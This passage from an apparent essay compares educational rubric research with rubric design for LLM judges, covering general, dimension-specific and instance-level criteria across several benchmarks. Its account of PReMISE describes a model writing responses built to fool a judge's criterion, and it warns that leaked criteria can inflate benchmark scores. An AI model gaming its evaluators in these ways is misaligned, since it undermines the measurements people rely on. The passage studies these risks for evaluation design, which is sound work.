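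Some purposes also require task-specific criteria. Moskal (2000), in *Scoring Rubrics*, describes a course in which students give talks on different historical events. A teacher assessing speaking can use one general rubric for all the talks, and students can use the feedback from one talk in the next. But if the teacher wants to know whether students understand the events, the rubric may need different criteria for each talk, because events differ in causes and outcomes. Messick's framework supports this conclusion, since knowledge of a particular event is also a construct, and a rubric with no criteria about the event would not measure it.

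Teachers of writing and speaking raise a broader objection. In *Big Rubrics and Weird Genres*, Anson and colleagues (2012) argue that universities should abandon generic rubrics because each discipline has its own kinds of writing and speaking, with their own goals and "ways of knowing". They acknowledge that an all-purpose rubric seems simple and efficient and gives an institution a benchmark for improvement. They draw on analyses of unusual genres at their own institutions and years of experience helping faculty design assessments.

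The word "organised" can mean different things in different assignments. A lab report is organised if a reader can find the method and the results in their usual places, while a persuasive speech is organised if each point prepares the audience for the next. If both rubrics said "the work is well organised", the two examiners would look for different things, and their scores would look comparable when they may not be. A single rubric for every department could also lead teachers to set assignments that suit the rubric.

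Anson and colleagues offer arguments and cases rather than a controlled comparison, and their evidence doesn't show that every shared criterion fails. They object to criteria that claim to cover every genre, and want assessment to fit "discipline-based genres and contexts". That would still allow one rubric to be used for hundreds of lab reports. Read this way, their position is closer to Suskie's than the titles suggest.

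Moskal and Leydens raise a different worry, about criteria fixed in advance. An examiner who watches a trainee teacher may start to look only for the traits on the rubric, and so give a trainee with an unusual but effective style a low score that isn't valid. Moskal and Leydens blame the generality of rubrics, because criteria that summarise many performances can't cover the unique features of each one. But task-specific criteria don't necessarily solve this. If the examiner writes them before seeing the lesson and prescribes one way of teaching it, an original trainee may score even lower.

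### Suskie's continuum

Suskie's 2016 essay arranges rubrics from narrow to broad uses. For each use, the table below adds examples and the nearest rubric level in a hypothetical benchmark that contains only writing prompts.

| Type of rubric | What it covers | Example | Nearest level in a writing benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | One assignment | Names the causes of a war that an exam answer should include | Instance-level |
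| Primary trait | A family of similar assignments | One set of criteria for lab reports and another for persuasive essays | Dimension-specific |
| General | Many assignments with the same learning outcome, whatever their topic, purpose or audience | Grades focus, organisation and sentence structure | General |
| Developmental | Growth over a long period | Uses one scale for work from the first year to the last | General, with a longer scale |

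Primary trait scoring, the least familiar of these, is based on the idea that a few essential qualities decide whether a piece of work succeeds, and that these qualities vary with the type of assignment. An examiner grading a lab report therefore concentrates on the traits that matter in lab reports and leaves out those that matter only in persuasive essays. The rubric can be reused only for assignments of the same type.

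The last step on the continuum is the developmental rubric, a general rubric whose levels cover a wide span of ability. Suskie's example is the VALUE rubrics, which colleges across the United States use to assess broad skills. Suskie considers them so broad that they are hard to interpret and unsuitable for measuring progress within one course. On a scale that runs from the first year to graduation, most students will stay at the same level for a whole term.

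Suskie concludes that rubrics near the middle of the continuum may be more useful than those at either end. Students learn little they can reuse from task-specific rubrics, and the broadest rubrics are too imprecise to act on. The 2018 essay gives the example of academic writing in the humanities, which is often expansive, and business writing, which has to be succinct, so each needs its own rubric. A single college-wide rubric would have to leave out length or be wrong for one of them. Suskie names several writers who favour rubrics for families of assignments, including Richard Lloyd-Jones, Charles Cooper and Suzanne Lane.

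This judgment about what helps teachers and students comes from a literature review, and Suskie reports no experiment comparing all four types. The preference for the middle types may also depend on the rubric's purpose. An examiner who only has to mark one history exam and doesn't plan to teach from the rubric has little reason to avoid the narrowest type.

### What studies of reliability found

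Reliability is the consistency of scores. Educators distinguish consistency between examiners from one examiner's consistency over time, which can suffer when the examiner is tired or knows that the student usually fails. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) reports that examiners who use a rubric usually judge students' work broadly alike. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) cite work, including a 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby, reporting that teachers grade more reliably with a rubric than without one. They add that introducing a rubric alone may not guarantee effective assessment.

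These findings support the use of rubrics, but they don't show which scope is best. Guidance from the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) draws on the same 2007 review to compare analytic and holistic rubrics. It recommends analytic rubrics for identifying an individual student's strengths and needs, and describes holistic ones as cheaper for large-scale assessment. Both formats can be general or task-specific, so this advice doesn't settle the question of scope.

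Two studies from medical education compare general and task-specific rubrics more directly, and both favour general ones. In *Assessing a Capstone Research Project in Medical Training* (2022), pairs of examiners graded medical students' research projects with a generic rubric for two years and with task-specific rubrics for the next two. Examiners agreed more when they used the generic rubric, and fewer projects needed a third opinion to settle a difference in marks. The researchers had expected the task-specific rubrics to improve agreement, partly because of what examiners had told them.

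The design does not rule out other explanations, because the two rubrics were used in different years with different students, and examiners may have needed time to get used to the new forms. It is also unclear how narrow the new rubrics were, since the study's title uses the term "domain-specific" and its abstract uses "task-specific". They may have been closer to dimension-specific criteria than to a list of checks for one project.

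*Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment* (Schneider, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful comparison. At the University of Bern, 80 medical students took a practical ultrasound examination. Each student completed six of twelve possible stations, with a four-minute task at each. Two assessors watched every performance at the same time, one using a generic scale and the other a task-specific scale. Both scales awarded up to 30 points across the same five areas: image settings, handling of the probe, examination technique, interpretation and overall performance. The generic scale had the same brief prompts at every station, while the task-specific scale described what to look for at each one.

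| Measure | Generic scale | Task-specific scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Range of alpha across stations | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| Share of score variation due to students' performance (Phi) | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Stations needed for Phi to reach 0.65 | 10 | 13 |
| Average score | 75.4% | 78.0% |

Cronbach's alpha measures how far the scores in the five areas rise and fall together:

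$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of areas, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the scores in area $i$, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the total. If students who handle the probe well also do well in the other areas, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the areas' variances, and alpha approaches 1. But alpha is also 1 if an assessor forms one impression of each student and gives that student the same mark in every area. Vague prompts may encourage assessors to do this, so the generic scale's higher alpha isn't clearly an advantage.

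Because of this problem, Schneider and colleagues also calculated Phi, a statistic from generalizability theory, which separates the sources of variation in scores. Phi is less sensitive to uniform marking. It was also slightly higher for the generic scale, but they reported no significance test for the difference. Neither scale reached a Phi of 0.65, the minimum examiners usually want before making final decisions about students.

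More fundamentally, the study can't show whether two assessors using the same scale would agree, because only one assessor used each scale at each station. Schneider and colleagues think the task-specific scale inflated scores at stations with complicated anatomy, but the generic scale could have been too harsh there, and the study had no independent measure of the students' true skill to check either scale against.

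They also note that abdominal ultrasound is a narrow field in which assessors largely agree on what good work looks like. All 25 assessors were accredited physicians or trained tutors, and they had discussed practice videos before the examination. A generic prompt such as "examination technique" works well for them because they can fill in the missing details from memory. It might work much less well for assessors with no ultrasound experience.

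The results fit Moskal and Leydens's position better than either side's. Moskal and Leydens maintain that validity and reliability don't depend on the type of rubric, and that any type can work if it is designed carefully. They recommend trying out the rubric on sample responses, discussing disagreements, and giving examiners anchor papers, which are scored examples that show how the levels differ. Their position may be too neutral, since the Bern scales covered the same five areas and still performed differently. But the differences were modest, and they went against the usual belief that task-specific criteria are more reliable.

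Researchers have given even less attention to Messick's 1994 question of what evidence could show that a rubric captures a complex skill. Almost two decades later, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) observed that there was "surprisingly little empirical research" on it, even though rubrics had spread around the world.

### Which reasons carry over to AI responses

Messick's argument about constructs applies to AI evaluation almost unchanged. Developers usually want to know whether a model gives safe health advice, rather than whether it can answer one question about warfarin, so the score is useful only if the criteria represent that broader ability. The test that Authentic Education recommends also works for an AI rubric. An evaluator can try to write an answer that meets every criterion but would still harm the user. If this is easy, the rubric is incomplete.

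The argument still allows instance-level criteria, as it allows the rubric about Dena and Nakisha, provided evaluators explain how each check relates to the ability. "Offers paracetamol as an alternative" is a reasonable sign of safe advice if a competent pharmacist would offer it. If the check was included only because one expert's model answer mentioned paracetamol, it measures how closely a response resembles that expert's answer.

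AI evaluators can more easily avoid Popham's other concern, mistaking one task for the whole skill. Messick saw a conflict between depth and breadth because students need so long for each task. A model can answer thousands of prompts, so a benchmark can cover far more of a field than a school examination. However, a large number of prompts doesn't guarantee coverage. Moskal and Leydens point out that a student who solves fifty addition problems and two multiplication problems has shown very little about multiplication. Likewise, a large medical benchmark with hardly any questions on drug interactions would provide little evidence of how a model handles the warfarin case, whatever the scope of its criteria.

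Students can benefit from seeing the criteria, but a finished model doesn't learn from the rubric used to measure it. Popham's charge that task-specific criteria are useless for teaching is therefore irrelevant when a developer only wants to measure a model. It becomes relevant when developers use rubric scores for training, because training on a few narrow checks could produce a model that resembles a student who knows only one multistep solution.

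Even so, the classroom is only a loose comparison for training a model. Brookhart's argument concerns students who read the criteria and think about them, whereas a model in training may receive only a score. Training can also involve thousands of rubrics, far more than the dozen or so a student might see in a course. If thousands of health questions each have a criterion for their own specific danger, a model might learn to look for dangers in general, even though no criterion mentions that skill. The educational studies can't show whether this happens.

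Publishing instance-level criteria gives away the answers, just as showing students a task-specific rubric can. If the criteria end up in a model's training data, its scores on those prompts may be too high, as in Messick's example of a musician tested on sight-reading with a piece they have already practised. Shared criteria reveal much less, since "warns about any serious danger" doesn't reveal that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. A benchmark's developers could therefore publish the shared criteria and keep the instance-level ones private, but then outsiders couldn't find mistakes in the private ones.

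Educational evidence on reliability is a weaker guide, because LLM judges differ from human examiners. An LLM judge can favour a score because of its place in a list, as Xu and colleagues found, but it isn't affected by fatigue or resentment towards a failing student. It may also lack the knowledge that Schneider's assessors shared, in which case it resembles an untrained examiner and probably benefits from more specific criteria, as Dhole and Agichtein's result suggests. The Bern result may apply better to strong judges in fields where they have that knowledge.

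Educators' advice about rubric length applies poorly to automatic judges. Popham wanted three to five criteria and strongly opposed classroom rubrics longer than a page, and Suskie also recommends a single page. They wanted to save busy teachers time and keep students from losing sight of the main point. An automatic judge can work through far longer lists, though this takes more computing. But many small items can still crowd out the few important ones in the total score.

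Anson and colleagues' objection probably applies more strongly to AI than to universities. University assignments are all academic, but a general-purpose chatbot may write a condolence letter, a legal summary and a computer program. A criterion that covers all three has to be either very abstract or wrong for at least one. Benchmark developers may also face the pressure that a university-wide rubric puts on teachers, and choose prompts that fit the shared criteria over the messy requests people actually make.

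### Where the three-level scheme goes further

Educators combined criteria of different scope. For the history talks, Moskal suggested a rubric with general criteria for speaking and task-specific criteria for the event. This is the closest forerunner of a layered AI rubric. Moskal also warned that rubrics that add an overall judgment to separate criteria can count the same thing twice, and advised teachers to check whether one mistake was lowering a student's score more than they intended.

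Suskie's 2018 essay contains two more forms of layering. Professors who teach the same course can share the top half of a rubric and each add their own bottom half, so the bottom half varies by professor rather than by prompt. For teachers who want to check details such as five sources or three examples, Suskie recommends a shared trait called "Following directions" and a checklist for the particular assignment. This resembles a shared criterion with concrete checks beneath it, except that students complete the checklist themselves before they hand in their work.

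Hospitals have also adapted general criteria to local conditions. In *Locally adapting generic rubrics for the implementation of outcome-based medical education*, a team of doctors, clerks and residents combined generic rubrics for medical training with their hospital's existing assessment forms. Supervising doctors then assessed residents with both the generic and the local rubrics. The local rubrics were reworded for one hospital but applied to every resident there, so they added no criteria specific to a single case.

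None of these designs combines three levels in one rubric. Suskie's continuum has the closest categories, but it sorts whole rubrics for a teacher to choose among, whereas MTalk-Bench applies all three levels to each response. The educators argue most strongly for criteria that cover a family of related tasks, which in a mixed benchmark means the dimension-specific level. Many of them thought that criteria meant for every task were too vague, and Popham thought that criteria for a single task were worthless for teaching, even if they made scoring easier. An AI developer who adds general and instance-level criteria therefore needs other reasons, such as setting a minimum standard for all responses and helping judges without expert knowledge reach better verdicts.

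The AI scheme also departs from Suskie's advice on how to use the results. In 2016 Suskie proposed turning one institution-wide rubric into a family of related rubrics for first-year work, final-year projects and particular disciplines. Assessors would then look for patterns across these rubrics instead of calculating a total, because the criteria differ from one rubric to another. Du and colleagues average scores across conversations, although the dimension-specific and instance-level criteria differ between conversations, and report one number for each model.

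## General and dimension-specific criteria

Whoever writes a shared criterion usually has to word it before seeing most of the prompts it will apply to, so a flaw in one sentence can distort thousands of scores.

### What each level adds

General criteria set a minimum standard. An answer that ignores the question or contradicts itself is bad on any subject, so evaluators can apply these criteria without predicting which prompts will produce such answers. The weakness of general criteria is that competent models now pass most of them.

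Dimension-specific criteria add priorities to general ones. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), Lail and Markham of the company Composo AI measured how much a single sentence of such criteria helps. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a test for judges in which each prompt comes with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10 and is right only if the correct response alone gets the highest score. The standard prompt lists the general qualities of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Lail and Markham added one sentence for each of the test's five categories. The sentence for mathematics directs the judge to the logic, the steps and the final answer.

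With GPT-5.4 as the judge, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7%. It rose by 12 points in mathematics and 3.3 in safety, while the changes in factuality and relevance were within the noise. On prompts with exact formatting demands, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, also within the noise. The mathematics sentence probably stops the judge from rewarding a long, polished derivation with a wrong answer. The formatting sentence directs the judge to "every explicit constraint", but the judge still has to find the constraints and check them.

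Lail and Markham finalized their sentences before collecting any data, so they didn't tune them to the test. Averaging eight scores from the same judge raised accuracy to 81.5%, a much larger gain than the sentences gave. Adding the sentences to this averaging raised accuracy by about two more points and took almost no extra resources.

### Three ways to draw dimensions

Evaluators can define dimensions by capability, subject domain or aspect of quality. MTalk-Bench uses capabilities, such as understanding words or noticing background sounds. Capability dimensions work well when each prompt mainly tests one ability. If the dimensions are subject domains, such as health and tax law, specialists can write the criteria for their own fields.

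Aspects of quality such as accuracy, structure and style usually matter for every prompt, so criteria for them are general in scope, even if the evaluator reports a separate score for each aspect.

RewardBench 2's categories include a subject (mathematics), a capability (precise instruction following) and an aspect of quality (factuality). Mixing them causes little trouble in the benchmark because each example belongs to one category. Real requests have no such labels and may fit more than one category. For example, a user may ask for a proof in exactly three numbered steps, which requires both mathematics and precise instruction following.

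When dimensions overlap, one mistake lowers several scores. Suppose an evaluator grades answers to the warfarin question on accuracy, safety, helpfulness and clarity, with equal weights. An answer that says ibuprofen is safe to take loses points on the first three, so a single error can affect three quarters of the total score. That penalty might be sensible for this question, but the evaluator did not choose it deliberately.

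Dimensions can also fail to fit the prompt. A judge that must grade the creativity of an answer about dosage will reward or penalize something irrelevant. A subject label can mislead in the same way. "How do you pronounce warfarin?" is arguably a health question, but referring the user to a pharmacist would be absurd.

### Dimension bias and description bias

*CAMIEval* (Fan, He et al., 2025) names two ways fixed dimensions fail. *Dimension bias* occurs when the dimensions no longer separate good responses from bad ones, because recent models do well on all of them. *Description bias* occurs when a dimension's general description does not match what the judge assesses for a particular instruction.

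In one example, a user asks for a snack that takes less than five minutes to make. One response lists five snacks, and the other suggests a peanut butter and banana sandwich. Both are fluent and relevant, so a judge can't choose between them on those dimensions, which is dimension bias. If the judge considers whether each response meets the user's needs, it prefers the list for its extra detail even though the user asked for one snack, which is description bias. A judge given the concrete question "Does the output provide exactly one snack suggestion?" picks the sandwich. But many people who ask for "a snack" would be happy with five ideas, so the concrete question may be too literal.

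*CAMIEval* starts from three shared dimensions: relevance, factuality and adherence to the instruction. A language model rewrites each one as a question about the given instruction. When the judge scores a single response, the model also adds dimensions specific to that instruction. It derives them by comparing a good reference answer with a weak one from a model trained to write mediocre text.

Fan and colleagues tested the rewriting on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses. In many pairs, the worse response looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction. GPT-4o picked the better response in 88.9% of pairs with the rewritten questions and 86.9% without them, and Qwen2.5-72B did so in 83.1% and 81.3%. Both judges improved, but only by about eight pairs each, which is weak evidence that description bias matters much.

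The data on dimension bias came from InstruSum, which contains 400 summaries written to specific requests. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and human scores when the judges also had a reference answer.

| What the judge used | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Three shared dimensions and instruction-specific ones | 0.572 | 0.505 |
| Coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, from an older benchmark | 0.539 | 0.425 |
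| Three shared dimensions only | 0.509 | 0.484 |
| No dimensions, only a request for a score | 0.517 | 0.440 |

The full method did best with both judges, but GPT-4o did no better with the three shared dimensions than with none. If the four older dimensions replaced all the others, as the description implies, GPT-4o also did better with them than with the three new ones. This counts against the claim that older dimensions have stopped working. The results support adding prompt-specific dimensions more clearly than using any particular set of shared ones.

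### Early attempts to fit shared criteria to human scores

Two systems from 2024 kept the criteria the same for every text and used human scores to decide how much each one should count.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *HD-EVAL*, had a language model split a task, such as judging summaries, into broad criteria. They then fitted a small statistical model to human scores to estimate which criteria mattered most, and the language model split only those further, down to three layers. On news summaries, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ones was 0.538 without splitting, 0.576 with one layer and 0.617 with three. On conversations, it fell from 0.567 without splitting to 0.535 with one layer, but rose to 0.616 with three.

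Much of the gain came from the learned weights. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with a plain average, the correlation on one set of texts generated from data fell to 0.406, below the 0.436 that GPT-4 reached without splitting the quality into parts. Splitting a quality into many parts may therefore not help if nobody knows how much each part matters.

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) focused on differences between human judges, since one person's 3 out of 4 may be another person's 4. Its rubric had eight questions about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations, and a ninth about overall satisfaction. GPT-3.5 gave a probability to each possible answer to each question. A small neural network then used all these probabilities to predict how each of 24 human judges would respond. Some of the network's weights were shared by all the judges, and others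 were specific to one judge.

On conversations about IT problems, the typical error in predicted satisfaction was below 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, about half the error of GPT-3.5's unadjusted scores. When Hashemi and colleagues adjusted only the satisfaction question, predictions improved but were still poor. The other eight questions were therefore useful evidence, even though GPT-3.5's answers often disagreed with people's. The method requires earlier ratings from each person whose scores it predicts.

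### PReMISE: mining criteria from preferences

In both systems, the criteria came from researchers or from a model's general knowledge. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, extract them from records of which of two responses people preferred. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of responses and lists 5 to 15 criteria on which they differ.
2. Software groups criteria with similar meanings, and a model merges those that measure the same thing. It may merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. Accuracy about biology and accuracy about SQL, a database language, therefore stay separate.
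3. The grouping and merging repeat for up to ten rounds. On UltraFeedback, one of four preference datasets, this reduced a pool of 3,151 criteria to 711.
4. The program keeps the criteria with the most support and picks a varied set from them. On UltraFeedback, 40 criteria each had at least ten of the original ones behind them, and 20 of these made the final rubric.

Roy and colleagues, who work at Amazon, treat the judge and the rubric together as the measuring instrument. Under a rubric that calls for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, a judge may give high marks to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days for electronics. A reader who saw only the rubric would find nothing wrong with it. They therefore audit the judge's behaviour under each rubric on four axes:

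- *Structural adequacy.* Three models vote on whether each criterion measures one behaviour, avoids contradictions, has clear limits, can become a concrete question, and needs no information beyond the prompt, the response and any supplied context.
- *Reliability.* The audit measures whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether scores stay stable when the criterion is paraphrased.
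- *Preference fit.* The audit measures how many criteria apply to a typical prompt, how many separate qualities they capture, and how often the judge picks the response that people preferred.
- *Adversarial robustness.* One model writes responses that try to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The judge scores them, and a third model, which doesn't see the scores, decides which high-scoring responses are exploits.

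The robustness figure is the *verified fool rate*, the share of attacks that score at least 7 out of 10 and that the third model classes as exploits. There are 500 attacks on each criterion.

The number of separate qualities, which Roy and colleagues call effective dimensionality, gives a way to measure overlap:

$$\text{EffDim} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the variation in scores that lies along the $i$-th independent direction. Two unrelated criteria whose scores vary equally count as 2, and two whose scores always rise and fall together count as 1. If their correlation is 0.9, they count as about 1.2, so the second criterion adds little.

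The audit covered six methods for producing shared criteria. The table includes AgentEval, which derives criteria from a task description, and Auto-Rubric, which derives them from preferences. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two judges.

| Rubric | Criteria | Share that apply to a prompt | Separate qualities | Agreement | Fool rate | Accuracy on human preferences |
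|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 4 | 82% | 3 | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | 10 | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, as mined | 20 | 58% | 15 | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 20 | 34% | 11 | 0.50 | 43% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, after rewriting | 18 | 58% | 14 | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |

No method was best on all four axes. AgentEval's criteria apply widely but capture only three separate qualities, while Auto-Rubric's seldom apply. Auto-Rubric also had the lowest agreement in this table and the lowest fool rate, so a rubric on which judges agree isn't necessarily hard to exploit. The mined PReMISE rubric is meant for reuse across prompts, but only 11 or 12 of its 20 criteria apply to a typical prompt. Many of the 20 are dimension-specific criteria that are not labeled as such.

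The last two rows show the two repairs, selection and rewriting. Selection keeps only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scores higher. Paired responses often differ in length, for example, but if the longer one is preferred only half the time, a criterion about length is useless. In rewriting, a model studies the judge's mistakes and proposes edits to the criteria from a fixed list, such as adding a condition for when a criterion applies, a clause about what not to reward, or a cap on the score. The program accepts an edit only if the fool rate falls and agreement holds steady.

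Each repair improved one measure. Selection raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% but left the fool rate at 43%. Rewriting cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% but didn't improve accuracy, and agreement fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. The 68.6% accuracy only matches Auto-Rubric's, and Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges, predicted preferences worse with the selected rubric than with no rubric. The fool rates are also approximate, because people confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the third model identified.

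### DEER: a deep rubric with no instance-level criteria

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from professional standards. The benchmark's 50 tasks, spread over 13 subjects, each call for a research report. A panel of experts combined 80 standards, from guidelines on medical trials to rules for legal citation, into seven dimensions and 25 sub-dimensions. Ten outside experts then voted on whether each one was necessary and clear, and the researchers kept only those that passed.

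Five dimensions cover the quality of the report: fulfilment of the request, soundness of the analysis, structure, style and ethics. Below them are 46 criteria and 101 scored items. The other two dimensions cover the quantity and reliability of the evidence, and a separate program measures them by checking the report's claims against its sources. One path through the tree looks like this:

- **Dimension:** format and style
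  - **Sub-dimension:** writing quality
    - **Criterion:** the report defines technical terms and uses them consistently
      - **Item:** it defines specialised terms that its readers may not know
      - **Item:** it keeps to those definitions throughout

The judge scores each item from 1 to 10. Sixty-six items concern coverage, or whether the report contains everything necessary, and 35 concern quality, or how well it handles what it contains. Anchors describe five score bands. For quality, a 5 or 6 corresponds to a well-written master's thesis. The program excludes inapplicable items from the averages.

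The tree has four levels, but none of its 101 items refers to a particular subject. All of them are general in scope, because the same list applies to every report. This makes weaknesses easy to compare across tasks. Han and colleagues found, for instance, that AI research systems often fail to specify what their reports cover and leave out. A benchmark with new criteria for each task would need extra labels to detect that pattern.

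The comparison with human experts is less flattering to the tree. Two specialists gave each of 45 reports an overall score, and five LLM judges scored the same reports with more and more guidance:

| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Pairs ranked as experts ranked them | Agreement among the LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for one overall score | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| The five quality dimensions | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
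| The 101 items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| The 101 items and expert notes on the task | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |

The expert notes in the last row are specific to each task. For a report on value iteration, a method for computing the best sequence of decisions, they list twelve requirements, including a derivation of how fast the method converges. The prompt gives the notes "absolute priority", and a report that doesn't meet them can't earn a high score. The notes work much like instance-level criteria, although they aren't scored separately. The correlation of 0.73 therefore reflects both shared and task-specific guidance.

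The fixed tree alone correlated with the experts' judgments about as well as a single overall score. It ranked pairs of reports better than the single score, but the five dimensions without the 101 items ranked them equally well. The notes also helped little without the items, giving a correlation of 0.63. Judges seem to need the notes to know what a good report on the topic contains, and the items to check for it systematically.

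Each correlation is an average over 15 tasks with only three reports per task, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful. Because the experts gave only overall scores, the test can't show whether the judges' scores on individual items were right.

### What shared wording leaves open

The main weakness of shared criteria is that words such as "complete" and "well supported" don't specify what a particular prompt requires. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026), which presents a method for reusing old rubrics, gives the example of "budget compliance". For one request, this has to become a check that two nights cost no more than $300 in total, including fees and taxes. A judge with only the shared wording might count only the room rates and approve a hotel that costs $290 before tax.

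Defenders of shared criteria can reply that only the wording of this one is at fault. "The total cost, including taxes and fees, is within any limit that the user sets" would catch the over-budget hotel and still apply to every request with a budget. The PReMISE rewriting supports this reply, since it cut the fool rate by ten points without mentioning any particular prompt. Anchors, which describe the score bands, may help too. When Han and colleagues removed them, the rank correlation with experts fell from 0.71 to 0.63, although the ordinary correlation hardly changed (0.73 against 0.72).

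Better wording works best when the prompt contains the missing detail. The traveller mentions the $300, for example, so a careful judge can find it. Better wording can't supply knowledge the judge lacks, such as the risk of bleeding in the warfarin case or the points a specialist would expect in a report on value iteration.

Each exception also makes a shared criterion longer and less relevant to most of the prompts it covers. Roy and colleagues limit their rewritten criteria to 150 words. An evaluator who needs much more than that to cover one awkward prompt would do better to write a separate criterion for that prompt.

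## Instance-level criteria

BiGGen Bench, from 2024, was an early attempt to give every prompt its own criteria across a wide range of abilities. Its 765 prompts test nine capabilities, including reasoning, safety and planning (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025, *The BIGGEN BENCH*). Each prompt comes with a reference answer and a rubric describing what earns each score from 1 to 5. For one prompt, the judge checks whether the response predicts that Emma will cite Max's earlier experience to persuade him not to break a castle. With only a shared criterion about understanding people's intentions, the judge would have to work out the right prediction itself.

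People wrote about half of these rubrics from scratch. Eighteen of the coauthors and ten native speakers of other languages wrote 385 prompts with rubrics, and GPT-4 then drafted as many more, using these as examples. The coauthors checked prompts they hadn't written, revised those one checker flagged and removed five that two checkers rejected.

### Comparisons with shared criteria

Kim and colleagues had two LLM judges score responses using three kinds of criteria, then compared the scores with human ones. The general criteria came from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, and cover broad qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The domain-specific criteria came from FLASK, which has 12, including logical robustness and factuality. Both judges agreed with people most when they used the third kind, instance-level criteria specific to each prompt, with correlations of 0.62 for GPT-4-Turbo and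 0.58 for Prometheus-2-BGB, an open-source judge. With these criteria, Prometheus-2-BGB agreed with people more than GPT-4-Turbo did with the general criteria.

*SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 2,780 of the responses with four other judges. It also tested rubrics that a language model wrote for each prompt after seeing three examples from the same capability. The table shows how the judges' scores correlated with human scores.

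| Criteria | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Mixtral-8x7B | Prometheus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a request for a score | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.307 | 0.311 |
| General (MT-Bench) | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.273 | 0.289 |
| Domain-specific (FLASK) | 0.358 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.294 |
| Model-written for each prompt | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.288 | 0.333 |
| BiGGen Bench's own for each prompt | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.367 | 0.386 |

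BiGGen Bench's own criteria beat the general ones by 0.09 to 0.14 with every judge. FLASK's domain-specific criteria did worse than no rubric, and Kim and colleagues were surprised to see a similar weakness in their own test. They suspect the cause is that FLASK's designers chose their criteria first and then matched them to suitable prompts, whereas BiGGen Bench's prompts came first. A fairer test of domain-specific criteria would use ones written for BiGGen Bench's nine capabilities.

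The human raters also scored with each prompt's own rubric, which biases the comparison in favour of instance-level criteria. A judge given the same instructions as the raters will tend to agree with them, even if the emphasis in those instructions is wrong. This is less of a problem in the DEER comparison, because its specialists gave only overall scores. Judges also did better there with notes on the particular task.

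Zhan and colleagues left the reference answers out of their test because judges often ignored the rubric and relied on the reference instead. They also found that a rubric that doesn't fit the prompt can be worse than none. When they replaced the rubric with a randomly chosen principle unrelated to the task, the correlation between Llama's ratings and people's fell to 0.055.

### What an expert's criteria contain

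Dhole and Agichtein give an example from HealthBench that shows what an expert can add. The user is in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit, and wants to know what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric has 14 criteria, including these:

- An answer earns 10 points for explaining that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise.
- It earns 7 points for advice on cord prolapse, when the umbilical cord comes out ahead of the baby. The user should raise the hips and not push the cord back in.
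- It loses 10 points for recommending manoeuvres that people in labour can't perform on themselves, such as rotating the baby's shoulders.

Few judges would reliably derive the last two from a shared criterion such as "the advice is safe and complete". The penalty is especially hard to foresee because the manoeuvres are real obstetric techniques, but it is wrong to suggest them to this user.

Qwen3-14B wrote ten criteria for the same conversation without seeing any examples. They cover transfer, urgency and warning signs in general terms, but not cord prolapse. Five of them mistakenly assign negative points to good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency, so an answer that met all ten would earn 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. Errors like this may explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics written this way, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

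The physicians' rubric also has a flaw. One criterion awards 7 points for advice that "light pressure" may help a prolonged labour, and another deducts 10 points for recommending light abdominal pressure, which it classes as an irrational measure. The same sentence could meet both criteria.

Dhole and Agichtein compared criteria of different scopes and found that conversation-specific ones best separated physicians' answers from deliberately bad ones. They also tested judges with no rubric, which gave each answer a single score. Judges with a rubric ruled on one criterion at a time. The test measured how often the physician's answer scored higher than the bad one. The Qwen judges did better with either the conversation-specific criteria or the 37 criteria for clusters of conversations than with no rubric. Dhole and Agichtein don't report the same advantage for the five broadest criteria.

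A later study, *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the test's answer key. It found that expert rubrics preferred the physician's answer to the bad one only about 60% of the time, though it counted every criterion equally, which may have obscured some differences. It also found that the method used to make answers bad caused them to fail between 9% and 37% of the expert criteria they had previously passed, depending on the model that wrote them. Many of the "bad" answers were therefore still fairly good, so the test is better evidence for the order of the three kinds of criteria than for the size of the differences between them.

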